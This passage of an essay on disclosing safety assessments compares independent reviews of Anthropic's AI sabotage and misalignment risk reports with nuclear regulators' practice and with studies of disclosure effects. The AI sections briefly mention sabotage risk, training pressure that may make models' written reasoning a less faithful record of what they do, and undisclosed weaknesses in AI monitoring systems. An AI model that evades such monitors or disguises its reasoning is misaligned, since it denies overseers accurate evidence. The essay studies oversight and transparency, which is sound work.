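Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in Anthropic's risk report as well as on its argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were convincing, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It also considers whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. That question resembles the public interest test in British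 information law, except that METR could not order Anthropic to release anything.

METR found that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, and that protecting trade secrets and preventing misuse justified them on balance. Only two pieces of missing information were material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR used this estimate to judge whether Opus 4 might be far more capable than expected. The other was an account of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR used this account to judge whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1.

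At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report that it had shared this information, so readers knew the figures existed but not what they were. METR could not directly verify the compute estimate, so readers had to trust METR about it, which in turn had to trust Anthropic.

METR's private questions led Anthropic to improve its risk report before publishing it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers treat as evidence of what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR published the checklist of assumptions it had asked Anthropic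 to confirm, but not Anthropic's answers. It had managed to interview only one employee to check those answers.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The withheld information supported the company's case in 2025, at least for Opus 4.1, but in October 2026 the withheld examples counted against part of its case.

### When most of the evidence is confidential

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on the danger of AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Readers could compare the two versions of the review, which they can rarely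 do with a nuclear regulator's drafts.

Confidentiality became a much bigger problem in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

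METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it, but only METR and Anthropic had seen it. A trusted reviewer's summary would have been nearly as good as the original if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Effect of the withheld evidence |
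|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | The full report, written answers and some internal material | Publication review under a nondisclosure agreement | Two items mattered, and METR thought it right to withhold them |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The full report only | Veto and unlimited redaction, neither used | Made the monitoring look weaker |
| Automated research section, November 2026 | The full report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every important redaction |
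| Research acceleration, November 2026 | The same | The same | Most of the best evidence is missing |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the third review in the table, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has also developed a standard statement about redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers of ONR's Sizewell C report can't tell whether the words replaced by "[REDACTED]" affected the inspector's judgement. ONR could add a statement like METR's to its assessment reports with almost no extra work.

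### Terms for publishing reviews

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR's misalignment review, Anthropic announced new terms for future work with independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and office space.

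Anthropic gave up its veto, but it may still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

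In American reactor licensing, the owner of confidential information must submit an affidavit explaining why it should be withheld. Anthropic submits no affidavit for its redactions, but an outside reviewer who has read the redacted text can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. If the reviewer is willing to do so, that could embarrass the company more than a routine affidavit would.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR states on its list of assessments that it takes no payment for this work, although companies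 give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

These objections don't prove that any review was too lenient, and a reviewer that calls a report "far from adequate" is not obviously beholden to the company. But Anthropic could replace METR with a more lenient reviewer, whereas EDF can't replace ONR. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that other scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. This is a partial remedy, and it works least well where a company has redacted most of the evidence.

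OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a good deal because one of the assessments, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts only six weeks.

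In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme broke that promise. Many researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The most useful clause may be one that lets the reviewer disclose the limits of its assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency": OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that within three weeks Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a finding.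 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but they know to consider the scope when they read Apollo's eventual report.

### What the law lets companies withhold

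California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not the full assessments. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which most large developers have signed. A company that follows the code sends the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model and publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

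| | California's SB 53 | The EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to cut | The company | The company |
| Grounds for cutting | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would undermine safety or security measures |
| Must the company explain the cuts to readers? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No |
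| Do officials see the full text? | Not routinely | Yes, unless national security law forbids it |
| Must officials publish an assessment? | No | No |

California also makes companies keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could presumably obtain it later. Large developers assess the models they use internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't request the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, with the details combined and made anonymous.

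The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in what companies send them. Anyone can ask for the Commission's documents under the EU's general access law, but that law also has an exemption for commercial interests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law and created an office within the Department of Financial Services that is to issue annual reports. These reports could become the first regular official publication on the subject in the United States, depending on how much the office chooses to say about individual companies.

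Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor required by law would be harder to dismiss than one the company invited. There will be no audits to read for at least another year.

California's law gives the public reasons and the European code gives officials the full text, but neither does both, though a law easily could. Neither gives readers a government expert's judgement of a particular model, comparable to the judgements in ONR's project assessment reports. Nor does either require companies to answer the public's questions, which designers of new British reactors are supposed to do.

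### Reasons for secrecy that are particular to AI

AI developers' secrets are unusually easy to copy. A rival developer might use a description of a better training method within weeks, whereas someone who reads how a pump works still needs a factory to make one. This is a good reason to withhold the method, but it hardly justifies withholding how often a safeguard failed, because that would help a rival very little.

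Copying can also be desirable. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies already study each other's public reports to learn how to handle problems such as monitoring, but find too little practical detail in them. Companies find it legally and socially hard to share such details privately, so good safety methods spread mainly through publication. NOPSEMA made the same argument about offshore equipment.

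Disclosure is hardest when the information needed to assess safety is also a commercial secret. METR was trying to assess how quickly AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, which is exactly what a competitor would want to know. Anthropic could publish a range instead of a figure, but the tribunal case about the Redcliffe Bay fuel depot showed how little a reader can learn from a wide range. Showing the evidence to a second, unconnected group of reviewers would help more. If they disagreed with METR, the public would at least know that the evidence was open to dispute.

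With more reviewers, secrets could also leak from more places. METR reports on its *Updates* page that attackers stole a key to publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A risk report could also help someone misuse a model, for example by describing what its safeguards fail to stop. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with fault analyses. ONR decides what to publish by level of detail, and that approach works here too. METR has disclosed that its staff found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers need to know that such weaknesses exist, how serious they are and whether the company has fixed them, but not how to exploit them. Once a company has fixed a weakness, it can often release more about it, but some dangerous information, such as help with biological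 weapons, will never be safe to publish.

Publishing test questions can make the test less reliable for later models, a problem that hardly exists in other industries. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested. METR's 2025 review ends with a long random code of a kind that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training, but this works only if they look for the code.

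Evaluators can keep current questions private and still publish the number of tasks, the scoring method, the results and a few sample questions. They can release the remaining questions when they retire the test. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the questions are good, so someone independent of both the company and the test's author should read them.

The last argument is that models change too fast for publication to be worthwhile. A reactor's safety case may stay relevant for decades, but METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's report applied. By then, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

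Developers reuse their arguments, so a late review can still correct the next report, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report was meant to do. In the August report, Anthropic cites experience with its earlier models as evidence that the newer ones are unlikely to be badly misaligned, so a mistake about an old model could carry over to its successors. METR agreed in 2025 that Anthropic's conclusion would also hold for later models within a defined scope.

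The fast replacement of models also weakens the case for long-lasting secrecy. If a model is obsolete within a year, many details about it will have lost their commercial value by then, although a training method may stay valuable for longer. California already makes companies keep the text they redact for five years, so it could require them to review their redactions when they retire a model and release whatever no longer needs protection.

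## Measured effects of publication on regulators and firms

Most arguments about publishing safety cases rest on single episodes, such as the public letter about boron in NuScale's reactor or the rewritten borehole logs at Tsuruga. These episodes can't show what would have happened under different rules. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison, such as between similar firms when only some received publicity, or between the same officials before and after a change in disclosure. Economists and medical researchers have found several such comparisons, nearly all outside nuclear safety.

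The argument about publication also contains at least nine separate claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

| Claim | Closest measured evidence |
|---|---|
| Outsiders find errors | Reanalysis of drug trials |
| Assessors take more care | Transcripts of US central bank meetings |
| Firms behave better | Workplace safety press releases, restaurant grades, French nuclear plants |
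| Lessons spread between firms | Workplace press releases, but only indirectly |
| The public trusts the regulator more | Very little |
| Documents become guarded | Central bank transcripts |
| Frank discussion stops or moves elsewhere | Central bank transcripts and votes |
| Publication uses up staff time | Budgets for restaurant grading |
| Publication helps attackers | No measurements |

### Publicising one employer's violations

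The strongest evidence that publicity changes firms' behaviour comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not publish the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA told local newspapers and trade magazines about the larger fine.

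In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study how other employers reacted. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Serious injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In an earlier version with the same title, Johnson (2017) put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate evidently depends on the method of calculation.

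Employers improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Neighbouring firms may have learned from the press releases which hazards to look for, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because that knowledge should have helped regardless of union strength. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. In slides on the study, Johnson (2022) adds that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong.

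A nuclear regulator should not expect an effect this large from publishing its assessments. OSHA's press releases named an employer, a fine and some easily understood faults, while the report on the Sizewell C company's fitness to hold a licence runs to about 150 pages. American inspectors also visit fewer than one workplace in a hundred each year, so many employers had probably given little thought to being caught. Nuclear operators deal with their regulator constantly, so there is less for publicity to improve. A short announcement each time ONR rates a submission red would be closer to what Johnson studied. The finding about unions is more applicable, because it suggests that publication works when some readers can act on it. Offshore safety representatives might be able to do so.

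### The restaurant grades that may not have prevented illness

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. The scheme became a favourite example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 places worldwide have since adopted grading.

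Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the evidence did not support the earlier conclusion that grading reduced illness. They replaced the original five years of hospital data with records from 1983 to 2009, which showed that one of the worst salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California a few years before grading began. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak subsided. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

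Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, defending their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the comparison that matters most if a regional outbreak was responsible.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer behaviour, so publication may well have changed both. But scores are an unreliable measure of health, because they can also rise when inspectors become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. ONR's green, amber and red ratings could come under similar pressure if newspapers began to report them as a league table. The inspector's reasons are more useful to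 readers than the colour, and harder to inflate.

### Local watchdogs at French nuclear plants

The study closest in subject to nuclear safety cases is about France, where a 2006 law requires every département with a nuclear site to fund a local commission. Its members include elected officials, environmental groups and plant workers' unions. They meet the plant's managers and the regulator two or three times a year, receive a list of recent safety events, and inform the public. Annual budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000, and the richer commissions can hire independent experts.

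Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, used a commission's budget to measure how closely it watched the plant. Comparing budgets directly with events would mislead, because a troubled plant may attract a bigger budget. The researchers therefore looked at years in which a département had misjudged its revenue. When it collected more than expected, the commission tended to receive more money two years later, for reasons unrelated to the reactors.

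Bizet and colleagues had 234 yearly observations of reactors from 2008 to 2015. An extra €2,000 for a commission improved managers' compliance with the rules on reporting safety events by about 1 per cent. Automatic reactor shutdowns, which are hard to hide because the electricity stops, did not change significantly, and neither did production lost to unplanned stoppages. Unplanned use of safeguard systems, which is also hard to hide, fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the commissions made managers report more honestly but did not significantly improve the care managers took over safety.

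The evidence for more honest reporting is moderate at best. When the researchers compared each reactor only with itself over time, the rise in reported events was significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. A later version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), used records going back to 1978 and again found a significant improvement in compliance, with "little or no direct effect on safety".

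The French commissions could question managers in person, which readers of a published assessment cannot do. If even the commissions had little effect on safety, putting a report online is unlikely to have a large one. Honest reporting is still valuable, because regulators and other plants learn from minor events. The result also means that an increase in reported incidents after a regulator becomes more open may be a good sign.

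None of these studies measures whether publishing a regulator's assessment of a safety case prevents accidents, and probably no study could. In a working paper on the restaurant data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, so sounder methods could not reliably detect even substantial effects. Reactor accidents are far rarer than such outbreaks. Suppose a reactor has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation on average, and publication halves that rate. Researchers comparing 200 reactors with publication and 200 without it would need about 2,300 years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and would expect about 23 accidents in the first group and 46 in the second over that time.

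Studying routine compliance or smaller incidents is more practical. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, uses data on inspections and employees' emergency training at every American nuclear plant. Researchers could use similar data to study the effects of publication. The French result is a reason for caution about incident counts, which reflect both how often incidents happen and how often managers report them.

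### What outsiders found in drug regulators' files

Medicine provides the best evidence that outsiders can find errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts its staff's reviews of many approved drugs, and these reviews are much like nuclear assessment reports. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and several colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published.

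The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, whereas the FDA had judged 51 per cent positive.

Turner's team could do this because drug companies had to tell the FDA about their trials before running them, so the agency knew how many there were. Japan's nuclear regulator had no list of Chubu Electric's earthquake simulations. If companies had to declare important simulations in advance, readers could at least tell if any were missing.

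Turner found the errors in the journals, though, not in the FDA's reviews. The study is good evidence that a regulator's files can be used to correct what everyone else believes, but weaker evidence that outsiders correct the regulator's mistakes.

The dispute over the flu drug Tamiflu came closer to testing official judgement. Governments had stockpiled the drug, partly in the hope that it would reduce hospital admissions. Reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, spent more than four years trying to obtain the full trial reports. In 2014 they concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, and that there was no good evidence that it reduced admissions. The following year, a different team, funded by the manufacturer, reported that it did reduce admissions among people who actually had flu. The two sides still disagreed after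 publication, but both had now seen the data.

Far fewer outsiders can check a safety case than a clinical trial, which thousands of academics can reanalyse and build a career on doing well. Someone who can check a reactor's fault analysis probably works for the industry or its regulator, which is one reason British reactor designs have attracted so few searching comments. The drug studies also depended on numbers that a summary would have left out. Publishing detailed figures would therefore help most in subjects with many independent specialists, such as earthquakes, flooding and the strength of metals.

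### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The best data on how experts behave when others will read their discussions come from central banks rather than safety regulators. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts of all these meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish past transcripts, and future ones after five years. Greenspan had feared that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

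*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares meetings in the four years before and after the change, using software that sorts text by topic. When members discussed the state of the economy, they used about 50 per cent more numbers than before. When they discussed what the committee should do, they spoke at greater length but asked fewer questions and made fewer separate statements, so the meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches.

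Some of this may have had other causes, since economic conditions shifted over those years and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers used more figures and covered more topics than experienced members did after the change, which suggests better preparation. In the policy discussion, they interrupted less and expressed less dissent.

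So publication seems to have made members both more careful and more guarded. To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how much the topics each member raised influenced what colleagues said later. Newcomers became more influential, especially with Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This is suggestive, but influential remarks aren't necessarily correct.

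Other researchers disagree about how much was lost. In LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), Woolley and Gardner report that releasing the transcripts had no significant effect on how much members reasoned with each other, after their model allowed for who was in the chair, economic conditions and other factors.

Calomiris (2020) thinks that members of the US Federal Open Market Committee now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and he cites their formal votes as evidence. The committee consists of Washington-based governors and presidents of the regional reserve banks. Governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, or between five and six a year, but only four in the next 20 years. The presidents' dissents fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Publishing the transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because both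 groups faced the same publicity, though governors may have had more opportunity to talk privately. Japan's nuclear regulator reduces the problem of discussions moving out of public view by publishing records of its smaller meetings with companies.

In the most recent study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) used a statistical model of committee members' recommendations from 1970 to 2008. They estimated that publishing the committee's discussions raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, with members doing better in recessions and worse in booms. Pressure to conform increased among governors but fell among presidents. The main benefit came from members suppressing their habitual preference for high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased.

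These conclusions depend on the model, which estimates both what members privately knew and what the right policy was. Still, the mechanism is plausible for safety assessors. A specialist with a reputation for being strict or lenient with companies might follow the evidence more closely if outsiders would read the report.

The Federal Reserve studies support treating written assessments and early conversations differently. An assessment is already a prepared document, so if publication makes its author prepare more thoroughly, that is mostly a gain. An inspector's first phone call to an engineer about a strange test result is more like the open discussion that shrank after 1993. A regulator could publish the assessment promptly and release notes of early conversations later, or only in summary. Central bankers evidently changed their behaviour despite the five-year delay, so even late publication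 may affect how carefully people work, although it comes too late for anyone to influence the decision.

### When being watched makes an expert conform

Economic theory offers one reason why publication might make an assessor's judgement worse. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) models experts who want to look able but do not know how able they are. He shows that these experts can ignore what they know when others see their decisions as well as the outcomes, rather than the outcomes alone.

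Prat's example uses abstract numbers, but it applies reasonably well to safety assessors. In this version, half of all pumps have a flaw and half of all assessors are competent. A competent assessor always recognises a flawed pump but can only guess about a sound one, while a weak assessor guesses about both.

Suppose the public learns only whether the assessor was right. Competent assessors who report honestly are right 75 per cent of the time and weak ones 50 per cent, so being right improves an assessor's reputation. All assessors therefore report honestly, and 62.5 per cent of reports are right.

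If the public also sees the assessor's report and expects it to be honest, people will use it to judge how likely the assessor is to be competent.

| | Assessor reported a flaw | Assessor reported no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The pump proves flawed | 67% | 0% |
| The pump proves sound | 50% | 50% |

Reporting a flaw is never worse for an assessor's reputation than reporting none, and may be much better. An assessor who thinks a pump is sound will therefore report a flaw anyway. If every assessor reports a flaw, the reports are right only half the time, and readers can no longer tell good assessors from bad.

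Publication makes assessors too alarmist in this example, but with more realistic numbers it can make them too relaxed. Suppose one pump in ten is flawed, and assessors judge pumps correctly three times out of four. Among 1,000 pumps, they will see signs of trouble in 75 of the 100 flawed ones and 225 of the 900 sound ones. Only one in four of the pumps that look worrying is actually flawed, so an assessor who mainly wants to be proved right does better to keep quiet, even though people living near the plant would want to know about the risk.

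*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows more generally that letting people see the consequences of a decision can do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as in reactor safety. Earlier theorists had thought such openness could only improve the decision.

Prat's model applies only partly to published assessments, because its expert chooses between two answers and gives no reasons. A real assessor can write that a pump is probably sound, note that 3,000 of the maker's 4,000 test starts were on an older model, and ask for monthly tests. Readers who understand this reasoning will think well of the assessor whether or not the pump later fails. The assessor loses this protection if the regulator publishes only a verdict or cuts so much of the reasoning that nobody can judge it, so on this argument a bare green or red rating is the worst thing to publish.

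ONR removes its specialists' names from their reports, which should weaken any urge to impress the public. This can't do much to weaken an urge to impress colleagues and future employers, who will often know who wrote the report because the industry is small.

In Prat's model, only the fear of being proved wrong keeps experts honest. The less likely people are to see a decision's consequences, the less often they can be shown the decision without encouraging experts to conform. Prat therefore suggests that governments wait until the results are visible before revealing decisions. A reactor may run for 60 years without an accident, so a safety regulator that followed this advice literally would hardly ever publish an assessment.

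A better response is for regulators to publish more outcomes, such as pump test results, inspection findings and overdue improvements, which are more common than accidents. If a regulator published these alongside its old assessments, readers could see which of its judgements had turned out well.

### Staff time, attackers and trust

There is little evidence on the costs of publication, though regulators often mention them. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grading, which increased its food safety programme's budget by about 19 per cent, according to Ho and colleagues. That money paid for a whole grading system, so it is a poor guide to the cost of redacting reports. The European Medicines Agency is a better example. It began publishing companies' clinical reports on new medicines in 2016 but suspended most of this work in 2018, when it had to move from London to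 Amsterdam and needed its staff for other tasks. Apart from reports on Covid-19 products, it did not resume publication until 2023.

None of these studies measures how much work it takes to redact a safety case or answer a request for one. If clearing each of ONR's 15 specialist assessments of Sizewell B took someone a week, the whole set would take about a third of a working year. That is not much time for a review that happens once a decade, but it would matter more if the only person able to do the work was the specialist needed for the next assessment. ONR charges companies for its inspectors' time, so it presumably has records that could be used to calculate a real figure.

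There are no comparable measurements of whether publication helps attackers. Attacks on nuclear and chemical sites are too rare for the kind of comparison Johnson made, and the authorities may keep secret what a captured plotter had read. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the danger is small, and regulators still have to judge how much a particular detail would add to what an attacker could already find out.

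Trust is easier to measure, but few people have measured it well. The 2018 evaluation of public engagement on a British reactor design relied mostly on the regulators' own staff for its favourable finding. A proper study could show one group of residents only the decision and a similar group the full assessment behind it, then ask both how much they trusted the regulator. But more trust is not always the right aim. If managers at a French plant began to report events they used to keep quiet about, people living nearby might trust the plant less even though its managers had become more honest.
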